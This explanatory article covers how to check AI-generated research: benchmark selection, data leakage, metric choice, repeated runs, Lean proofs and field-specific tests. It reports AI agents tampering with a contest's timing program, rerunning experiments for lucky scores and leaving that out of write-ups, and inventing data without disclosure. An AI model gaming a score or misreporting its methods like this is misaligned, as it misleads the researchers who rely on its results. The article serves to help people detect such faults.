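### Comparing the chosen benchmarks with the full list

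In the first experiment, the systems had to choose 4 benchmarks from 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. Random names hid the difficulty, but the best previous scores were higher on easier datasets. The researchers ran each system 1,000 times with these scores visible and 1,000 times without them.

The AI Scientist-v2 chose easy datasets more often when it had access to the scores. With the scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% without them. The share from the two hardest levels was 24.9% with the scores and 41.5% without them. These figures cover only the roughly one-third of runs in which the system named its benchmarks.

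Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but it selected the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The researchers had shuffled the list, so selecting by position did not favour any difficulty level. It could do so with a real list that starts with the easiest or most popular benchmarks.

To check for this fault, list every benchmark that the agent could have used, with the best published score on each, and mark the ones it chose. If all four chosen benchmarks are in the easier half of a list of 20, the probability of this happening by random choice is:

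C(10, 4) ÷ C(20, 4) = 210 ÷ 4,845 ≈ 4.3%

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An agent may have a good reason for an unusual choice, such as relevance to the research question, but the paper should state it. Running the method on a few omitted benchmarks, including a hard one, shows whether the choice affected the conclusion.

### Tracing the test data through the code

In the second experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will still disagree with the flipped labels, so its score should be about 80% or 70%. A much higher score suggests the program has used the test labels.

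Neither system looked at the test labels in its 20 runs, but both sometimes changed the dataset. The AI Scientist-v2 used a subset or made up its own data in five runs, which gave scores from 80.3% to 100%, and some of its papers did not disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed it.

A checker can borrow this method. If a program has two possible answers and a true accuracy of a, and the checker flips a fraction f of the test labels, the expected score is:

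a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

Flipping 20% of the test labels should lower an accuracy of 94% to about 76%. If the score stays near 94%, the program is probably using the test labels or different data.

The flipped labels would not reveal the leak in the invented skin cancer study, where pictures of the same patient were in both the training and test sets. The program's score would drop as expected, because it never saw the flipped labels. A full check therefore has three more steps:

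1. Find every line of code that loads the test data, and follow the data from there. Nothing from it should influence training, the selection of variables or the choice of settings.
2. Look for patients, duplicates or other related examples that appear in both the training and test sets.
3. Count the rows that the program actually used, and compare the total with the original dataset.

In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), every model given an empty dataset generated synthetic data instead of reporting that the task was impossible. The models differed only in whether they disclosed doing so.

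Leakage is common even in research by people. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites work on leakage that covered 294 papers in 17 fields. Correcting the leaks removed the apparent advantage of complex machine learning models over simpler methods.

### Recomputing the score with the standard metric

The third experiment tested whether the systems would report only the more flattering of two metrics. Both were versions of accuracy that gave more weight to complicated strings. One was:

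shape-weighted accuracy = Σ cᵢrᵢ ÷ Σ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the number of different shapes in string i, and rᵢ is 1 if the program classified the string correctly and 0 if not. The other metric counted colours instead. The researchers could make either metric come out lower by flipping labels on selected test strings. They ran each system 40 times and varied which metric the instructions mentioned first.

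Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately chose the metric that made its results look better, but the choices were often arbitrary. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, even when the other metric would have made the results look better. When the instructions listed the colour metric first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In 16 of its 40 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither metric and used something else, such as training loss.

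The remedy is to calculate the field's standard metric, along with any metric the instructions required, from the program's saved predictions. For example, if 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate but finds none of the sick patients. A paper that reported only the program's accuracy would therefore be misleading.

Results can also look different only because they use different units. Five runs in the eye study reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 for each extra letter of vision, while the reference gave 1.43 for every five letters. These are almost the same result, since 1.075⁵ is about 1.44, but a reader who missed the change of units would think the runs had found almost no effect.

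The checker should do the calculation outside the agent's own software. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable all tried to change what the timing program measured. Fable tried hardest, but it also found a method faster than the previous record. An attempt to manipulate a score therefore doesn't prove that the underlying result is worthless.

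### Counting the attempts

Even an honest score can mislead if it is the best of many. Suppose that an agent trains 20 versions of a model, and all of them are equally good, with a true average score of 80%. Random variation gives their scores a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best version is:

μ + σ × E₂₀ = 80 + 1 × 1.87 ≈ 81.9%

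Here μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation, and E₂₀ is the average of the largest of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution. The best version therefore looks about 1.9 points better than average by chance alone, and there is about a 97% chance that at least one version beats the average by 1 point or more. The expected advantage of the best version is about 1.2 points with 5 versions and about 2.5 with 100.

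*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports standard deviations above 1.5 points when the same agent repeats a set of programming tasks. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 attempts would look about 2.8 points better than average by chance alone.

The right σ depends on what varies between the attempts. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) argues that the usual standard error of a test score is too large, because all the candidates face the same test examples and so share much of their random error. The paper examines software that had picked its best model by test score. On 78% of the datasets, the gap between this software and its best competitor was smaller than the predicted effect of selection. That percentage may be too high, since the paper predicts the effect with the approximation σ√(2 ln K), which gives about 2.4σ instead of 1.87σ for K = 20 attempts.

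Luo and colleagues tested whether research agents select results in this way. They took 20 projects from each system and chose five attempts from each project, ranked from best to worst on the training, validation and test data. (Validation data is for comparing versions during development.) They then reversed only the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system's selection step made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones:

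| System | Chose the best attempt, original scores | Chose the same attempt, test scores reversed | Chose the worst attempt, original scores | Chose the same attempt, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A selection step that ignored the test scores would have made about the same choices both times. The experiment shows that test scores influenced both systems, but it does not show how much this inflated the results in their papers, because validation and test scores rarely disagree so completely in practice.

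Hiding the test data helps, but an agent that compares hundreds of versions on the same validation data can still choose one that scored well by luck. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that, in experiments with earlier agents on machine learning competitions, choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap roughly measures how much relying on validation scores can hurt an agent's results.

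Overfitting to validation data is avoidable. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested agents based on Claude on eight datasets and found that the agents' improvements were genuine, not just lucky validation scores. The agents did overfit when they had access to the validation data.

### Agents that reran the same experiment for a better score

An agent can also benefit from luck by repeating one method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

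When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Both recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some metrics, while Sol's left them out.

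Without this selection, little improvement remained. Fable 5's technique did not help. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and counted only changes within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. The remaining gain seems to have come from existing methods.

Two newer models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also failed to match SDPO, although both had probably seen the paper during training. The study covers only one research problem, so it doesn't show how often agents behave this way. Nor does it show that the newest models are poor experimenters in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human experts to reach the same scores on eight AI research tasks.

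A checker should count every training run in the logs as an attempt, even those that crashed or changed only the seed. If the logs are incomplete, the computing bill gives an upper limit on the number of attempts. For example, an agent that used 3,000 GPU-hours could have completed 60 runs of 50 hours each, even if its paper describes only one.

The checker should then rerun the chosen method and its rival equally often with new seeds and compare the averages. One more run of each is rarely enough. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) found that common practice identified the best of four methods for improving agents only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

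### How much the logs and code help

Luo and colleagues also measured how well an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

| Fault | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
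| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The improvement is large and consistent, and it supports the researchers' recommendation that journals require logs and code with AI-generated papers. But the researchers planted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match, and naturally occurring faults may be harder to find.

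With the full record, the model caught 78.3% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only 10 in 100 papers had a given fault, it would correctly flag about 8 of those and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90. A newer model might do better, but a flag from a detector like this one is only a reason to look at the code.

### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

A sound experiment can still lead to a wrong conclusion. A common error is to treat a null result, which shows no clear effect, as proof that there is no effect. An agent in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* made this mistake with a model's internal signals. According to one review, "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

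A confidence interval helps to show what a null result can rule out. Suppose that an agent runs two methods five times each, and the scores of both have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the new method's average is 0.2 points higher, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

0.2 ± 2.31 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ −1.3 to 1.7 points

The new method could therefore be a full point better or a full point worse. To claim that the methods are practically equal, the researcher should decide in advance the largest difference, in either direction, that would be unimportant, and then show that the whole interval is within those limits.

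Agents also give explanations that their own data contradict. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents ignored evidence in 68% of recorded attempts at problems that required testing hypotheses. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of these attempts.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5, by editing the data behind biology questions. When the researchers removed the evidence for the original answer, the agents said in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents' answers matched the new evidence in only 61% of runs. In most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict with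 established biology, which a scientist might reasonably cite as a reason to distrust the data.

These agents gave stable answers when the evidence was intact, so ordinary reruns would have made them look reliable. A better test is to swap the treated and untreated labels in a copy of the data and run the agent again from scratch on that copy. If the agent still concludes that the treatment works, its conclusion probably doesn't come from the data.

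A coding error can also produce a surprising result that the agent then explains away. In one run of the eye study, an error split the patients' records into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The agent reported that eyes with better vision at the start "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time, and did not look for a mistake. When a result contradicts what specialists would expect, the checker should inspect the code before considering the explanation.

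Finally, a conclusion may be much broader than the test behind it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 5 counted the documents in a collection that mentioned three particular research topics together. It found 29, compared with about 51 expected if the topics were independent. The agent claimed that this "quantitatively" confirmed that researchers had studied the topics in isolation. But documents usually concentrate on a few related topics, so almost any three narrow topics would appear together less often than if they were independent. The agent should have made the same count for other sets of three topics, including some that researchers are known to study together.

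## Testing a finding against the standards of its field

A method can be free of errors and still not establish its result. A flawless computer search of the first billion numbers does not prove a theorem about all numbers, and a strong pattern in genetic data does not show what a gene does. Specialists in each field treat certain tests as decisive, and some of these tests require far more resources than others.

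| Field | What usually settles the matter | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof or counterexample that others can check | Seconds to months |
| Simulation and machine learning | Agreement with known limits, and accuracy under new conditions | Hours to weeks of computing |
| Materials and chemistry | A sample with a measured composition and structure | Days to months in a laboratory |
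| Biology and medicine | Experiments in cells and animals, then trials in people | Months to many years |
| Social science | A design that rules out other causes | Often years, and sometimes no such design is possible |

### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible nearby. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map is reversible as a whole if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

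On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that breaks this rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Its three outputs are:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

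F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The mathematician Terence Tao explains the check in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). It has two parts:

1. Calculate the determinant. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, which leaves −2.
2. Put in the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). All three give (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can recover the input from the output.

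The second part takes a few lines to check by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, xy is −3/2, so F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, F₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

This check doesn't require the run record, and its result doesn't depend on where the map came from. Ramos and colleagues also verified the map in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs, and other people published checks on the day of the announcement.

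Checking the map is far easier than finding it. The determinant could have had more than a thousand non-constant terms, and all of them had to vanish, so Tao considers a discovery by brute force highly unlikely. Mathematicians have since explained much of the apparent miracle. The map is a disguised version of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any one of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same cubic. The result was already certain without this explanation, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true.

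### What a machine-checked proof settles

Few results are as easy to check as a counterexample. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, some of them very long.

A proof assistant makes such proofs easier to check. The most widely used one in this work is Lean, a programming language in which an author writes both the theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The word `sorry` makes Lean accept a step without proof, so a finished proof must not contain it. The proof also must not rely on extra axioms that assume what the author needs to show.

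OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that many of the proofs come with a Lean version. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean version at 42%. Within four days of the release, OpenAI withdrew 3 proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had warned that some results without a Lean version could have problems.

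The certified and uncertified results therefore deserve different levels of trust. One certified paper, 199 pages long, proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to study only the nine-line formal statement, which uses the standard library's definition of the function. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

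Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other new papers from the same release. Without a formal proof of the whole argument, a referee has to check all three papers, because an error in either of the other two could invalidate the result.

The number of attempts also matters for uncertified proofs. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. As an invented example, suppose that 300 of 4,000 attempts give a correct proof and that informal review catches 98% of the wrong ones. The review would still pass 74 wrong proofs, about a fifth of the proofs it accepted. A review that works well on a journal's usual submissions can be inadequate for a system that produces thousands of plausible failures. A kernel check avoids this problem because generating more wrong proofs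 does not make each one more likely to pass.

A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI published an average cost, equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and prompts for only ten results. These gaps make it harder to judge how capable the model is, but they do not affect whether a certified theorem is true.

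### Whether the formal statement means what it should

The kernel checks the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, so an error in that statement can make the proof worthless. For example, suppose that an agent has to prove the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. It writes:

For every N, there are two different primes p and q, with q greater than N, such that (p − q)² ≤ 4.

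In ordinary arithmetic, this is a correct version of the conjecture. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 101 is 0. The agent can choose p = 3 and any large prime for q, and the inequality holds. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem it proves is trivial.

When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Checking this takes a specialist, but there is much less to read than in the proofs themselves. For an earlier release in August, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people wrote the manuscripts with the help of the model that had found the results, and the model then turned each argument into Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a checker has twelve formal statements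 to read instead of 249 pages. OpenAI's files described the review at that stage as the work of AI agents.

A reader should look up every definition in the theorem statement, try the statement on small cases, and check that its assumptions can all hold at once, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. Settling the statement before the agent starts on the proof also helps. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to compare the finished proof with them. The agent then can't substitute an easier theorem unnoticed.

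Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, its Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean proof may offer no confidence in the argument it supposedly translates, because an AI system can change the argument until Lean accepts it. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

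This objection applies more to the paper than to the theorem. If the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true even if the written argument has a gap. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't rely on the Lean check as evidence that the step is correct.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical writing in every case. That is a good reason not to trust fully automatic translation, but a person can still check one short statement.

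A result about the six-dimensional sphere shows the same gap between theorem and paper. In August 2026, Alpöge announced that the sphere has a complex structure, which is a consistent way to label its points with complex numbers. Mathematicians had sought one since 1947. His paper, written with Claude, ran to nearly 100 pages, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called it so poorly written that checking it would take a while. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then proved a version of the statement formally. According to Kakaes, in *Transformation*, Abouzaid considers this enough for mathematicians to be confident in the statement, although they have only begun to work out how the formal proof relates to the written one.

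An influential 1996 paper claimed that no such structure could exist, and mathematicians now think it was wrong. A long human argument can also mislead a field for decades, so machine-checked proofs should be compared with actual human proofs, which can contain errors.

### Physical limits and unfamiliar conditions

No kernel can certify a simulation, but a correct simulation must agree with known facts, some of which are absolute limits. For example, an engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/600, or 50%, of its heat into work, so a simulated efficiency of 58% is wrong.

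Checking a result against special cases with known answers can also expose errors. 黄 reports that in one antenna task from PaperBenchX, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left the square out of a formula for a performance measure. Trying the formula on an antenna for which the measure's value was known would probably have exposed the mistake.

A simulation also has to give nearly the same answer on a finer grid. Suppose that a program calculates a temperature rise of 10.80 degrees on a coarse grid, 10.20 when the grid spacing is halved, and 10.05 when it is halved again. The change falls from 0.60 to 0.15, a factor of four, as it should for a method whose error is proportional to the square of the spacing. The estimate for an infinitely fine grid is then:

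10.05 − 0.15 ÷ (2² − 1) = 10.00

If the changes did not shrink, the answer would depend on the grid, and the checker could stop there.

These checks show that the program solves its equations properly, but the equations may be wrong for the problem. Simulated antennas can converge cleanly on the wrong design, as GPT-6-Astra's did in PaperBenchX. The decisive test is to compare the model's results with measurements that nobody used to build or adjust it. Machine-learning models need the same kind of test, with data that differ from the training data in the same way as the cases the models will be used on. A model for predicting crop yields in future years should be tested on whole years left out of its training, because a random selection of fields from years it was trained on would be too easy a test.

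*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes the Alloy Benchmark, a test of this kind built at ARIA, a British research funding agency. An agent adjusts 40 ingredients to improve a simulated material. Each experiment gives a noisy reading, and each one after the first 15 lowers the agent's score. The simulator scores the final material without noise, so a lucky reading during the experiments doesn't raise the score.

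They also created five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth, so that a model could not recall the answers from its training. GPT-5.5 discovered all five laws of the chemistry world. Neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics world. These figures come from the best of three runs, and the scoring does not penalise false laws. An agent that finds three real laws and invents two others can score the same as one that finds three and invents none. A field's own standards would be stricter, because a scientist using the results would not know which laws were false.

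### The dispute over A-Lab's new materials

In chemistry, the equivalent of a counterexample is a physical sample, but people can still disagree about what the sample is. The best-known dispute concerns A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that these compounds would be stable, and the paper described them as novel.

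The robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the products scattered X-rays. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly at an angle θ given by Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

A crystal has many sets of layers, so it produces a pattern of peaks that helps identify it. Software compared the measured patterns with those calculated for the target compounds and estimated how much of each target the sample contained.

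Two different structures can give almost the same pattern. Suppose a crystal contains iron and manganese. If the two metals share the same positions at random, the structure might repeat every 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If they alternate in layers, it repeats every 8. With X-rays of 1.54 ångströms, both versions produce a peak at a detector angle (2θ) of about 22 degrees, but only the ordered one produces another at about 11 degrees. This extra peak may be too faint to see because iron and manganese scatter X-rays almost equally. A program that checks only for the ordered version can therefore report a new compound when the powder is a familiar mixture.

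In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues went through A-Lab's published diffraction data by hand. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, and that about two-thirds of its claimed successes were probably known compounds in which the elements shared positions at random. They also found that automatic fitting of the data was not yet reliable enough to identify new materials.

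Ceder replied that a person could analyse the samples' diffraction patterns better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable defence of the robotic work, which did produce dozens of samples with little help, but it does not support the word "novel", the part of the claim that had attracted the most attention.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later correction, apparently to the A-Lab paper. According to the correction, "novel" meant new to the prediction system, not to science. The correction also removed one compound that had been in the training data.

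A-Lab did make and measure the samples, but the interpretation of the measurements was wrong. The outside chemists found the problem without making any new samples. A decisive test would have required fitting both the ordered and the disordered structure to each diffraction pattern, measuring the composition separately, and searching for known compounds in either form. For the most important claims, a second laboratory should also make the material.

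Practice has changed only partly since then. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, who set out a two-year plan for autonomous laboratories, report that equipment from different laboratories now works together much better. They want laboratories to record the origin and quality of data when they take a measurement, and their plan makes verification a separate goal. They note that several of the best-funded companies in the field have published little peer-reviewed evidence for their claims.

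### Biology and the question of who ran the experiment

Biology is harder still because even a careful experiment may answer only part of the question. Zitnik and colleagues observe that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. For each finding, it is worth asking which step a laboratory confirmed and who did the work.

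Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, has no laboratory. It spends up to 12 hours reading papers and analysing a dataset that people have already collected. The accuracy of the 102 statements that scientists checked depended heavily on the kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
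| Synthesis or interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The last group has only 19 statements, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The order still makes sense, because a scientist can repeat an analysis or look up a paper, while an interpretation goes beyond both. Readers care most about the interpretations, and the overall figure of 79.4% is too high an estimate for those.

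The Kosmos paper presents seven findings. Three matched results in preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not read during its runs, so work by human scientists already supported them. This is good evidence that Kosmos can reach sound conclusions from data. The other four, presented as new, need separate confirmation, and agreement among scientists who read the reports is not a substitute for an experiment.

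Google's Co-Scientist has stronger laboratory evidence. Its agents generate, debate, rank and refine hypotheses, and the paper about it appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Collaborating laboratories confirmed some of its suggestions in vitro, meaning in cells or tissue outside the body. These included existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia and possible targets for treating liver fibrosis. People chose the problems and ran the experiments. The results are a sensible reason to continue, but they show only an effect in a dish, and many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish do not help patients.

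Co-Scientist's most celebrated result was the hypothesis that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of viruses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had already established this mechanism in the laboratory but had not published it. The hypothesis therefore had better experimental support than most, but Penadés's team had made the discovery.

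Ferreira da Silva and colleagues give two more examples of laboratory confirmation. A team of AI agents designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers made the nanobodies and showed that they bound to variants of the virus. Robin's proposed treatment for an eye disease also did well in follow-up tests. People carried out the physical experiments in both cases.

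### Anthropic's molecular biology result

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, a system of 950 Claude agents searched a library of DNA sequences for 21 hours. It found a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme, rather than a wholly new sequence. Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology.

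Some biologists objected strongly, and critics pointed to earlier research and accused the company of exaggerating. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding clusters of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

Much of the dispute comes from treating several claims as one. Each needs its own test:

- The pattern exists. Anyone with the sequences can search for it again.
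- Nobody had described it. Specialists have to compare it with earlier papers and databases.
- It does something. Biologists have to remove or change the repeats and see what happens in a living cell or a test tube.
- It is useful. Someone has to turn it into a working tool, as others did with CRISPR.

In Anthropic's laboratory, human scientists test the agents' reports by experiment. These experiments can address the third claim, but they can't show that a pattern is new, and confirmation by an independent laboratory would carry more weight. The comparison with CRISPR suggests the fourth claim, but a pattern in DNA can't establish it by itself. It would be fair to credit the agents with narrowing a huge search to a promising candidate, which can be valuable even if biologists wouldn't call it a discovery.

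### Whether the design supports a cause

In social science, a conclusion can be wrong even when the data are accurate and the calculation is correct, because something other than the treatment may have caused the result. The risk of this depends mainly on how people were selected for treatment. A lottery should produce groups that differ only by chance before treatment, but if people chose for themselves, or an official chose for them, the groups probably differed from the start.

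A classic example is an American job-training programme from the 1970s that assigned places at random. In the version of the data that Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba analysed in 1999, men who received training later earned an average of $1,794 a year more than men the lottery left out. The same trained men earned an average of $15,205 a year less than men in a national survey. The second comparison doesn't measure the effect of the training, because the programme was for people who had struggled to find work, while the survey included many men with steady jobs.

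Adjusting for age, education and earlier earnings can bring the second comparison much closer to the first, but only if the data contain every important variable. An agent can try hundreds of adjustments and still not know whether it has found the right one. In this case, researchers could judge the adjustments only because they already had the answer from the lottery.

Without a lottery, a researcher can sometimes compare changes. Suppose that test scores rise from 60 to 70 in schools that introduce tutoring and from 62 to 68 in other schools. The estimated effect is:

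(70 − 60) − (68 − 62) = 4 points

This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without tutoring, so the checker should look at scores from earlier years. If scores in the tutored schools were already rising by 2 points more than in the other schools over a similar period, the estimate drops to about 2 points. One of the papers that Gao and Xiao re-examined had this flaw.

The checker should write one sentence describing how people came to receive the treatment, and ask whether that process could have affected the outcome other than through the treatment. Among the datasets that Bertran and colleagues gave their agents, the randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers could support a causal claim. The survey of television viewers could show that viewers of different channels had different opinions, but not that the channels had changed them. Some questions have no good design,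 and the conclusion should then claim only an association.

### Setting up the test

The same four steps work in most fields. Suppose an agent has designed a catalyst and claims it doubles the yield of a chemical reaction.

1. Name the decisive test. Here, it is the amount of purified product compared with the standard catalyst, measured on five new batches. A predicted yield from a simulation would not be enough.
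2. Set the pass mark before seeing the result. The chemists decide that the catalyst is worth developing if the 95% confidence interval for the yield ratio is entirely above 1.2. To support the word "doubles", the interval must also include 2.
3. Use a test that the agent could not optimise against. Someone else chooses the starting chemicals after the agent has submitted its final design.
4. Have someone independent run it. A second laboratory receives the two catalysts in bottles marked A and B, and learns which is which only after reporting the yields.

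Suppose that the five ratios are 1.9, 1.6, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.8. Their mean is 1.68 and their standard deviation is 0.19, so the interval is:

1.68 ± 2.78 × 0.19 ÷ √5 ≈ 1.44 to 1.92

The catalyst easily passes the first mark but fails the second, so the chemists should keep developing it and correct the claim. Without two marks set in advance, supporters could have called the same result a success and critics could have called it a failure.

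The second step takes more expert time than people may expect. According to 黄, specialists spent over 1,000 hours, or about 10 hours per task, working through the PaperBenchX tasks and writing down what would count as success. Reusing a standard that the field already has takes less time.

The third step can fail even when nobody intends to cheat. When Rowstron and Chadha left old logs where agents could see them, some agents searched these for answers instead of running new experiments. The researchers did not consider this dishonest, since old logs are relevant evidence, but the runs were no longer independent. A hidden test must be stored where agents cannot access it, because telling them not to look may not be enough.

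Independent checking matters most when the result requires judgement. Anyone can rerun a kernel check, so it hardly matters who does it first. But hoping for a particular result can bias how someone reads a diffraction pattern or decides whether a pattern in DNA is new. The A-Lab case shows how much a second group of specialists can change the conclusion.

### Where AI results already pass

In mathematics, AI results meet the field's standard. The Jacobian counterexample is correct, and so are the formally proved theorems whose statements match the original problems. Several of these results settle questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. They were tested at least as strictly as human proofs, many of which have been checked less thoroughly.

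The same is true in parts of computing where a program can test the result, such as a better optimisation method or a solution to a scheduling problem. Some results in biology have passed a real but more limited test, including the nanobodies and the drug effects that laboratories confirmed in vitro.

The record on open-ended research is weaker. None of the 135 papers by agents in *Into the Unknown* met all of the scientists' criteria, although requiring a paper to meet every one is strict. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no agent had yet made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment entirely on its own. King would date the first such discovery much earlier, because he credits Adam with discovering new knowledge about yeast through its own physical experiments. His team then confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand.

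These disagreements are mostly about how much of the work the AI system did. That matters for predicting what AI systems will be able to do alone, but it is not a reason to doubt a particular result, such as the finding that a nanobody binds to a virus.

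## Using AI reviewers to carry out the tests

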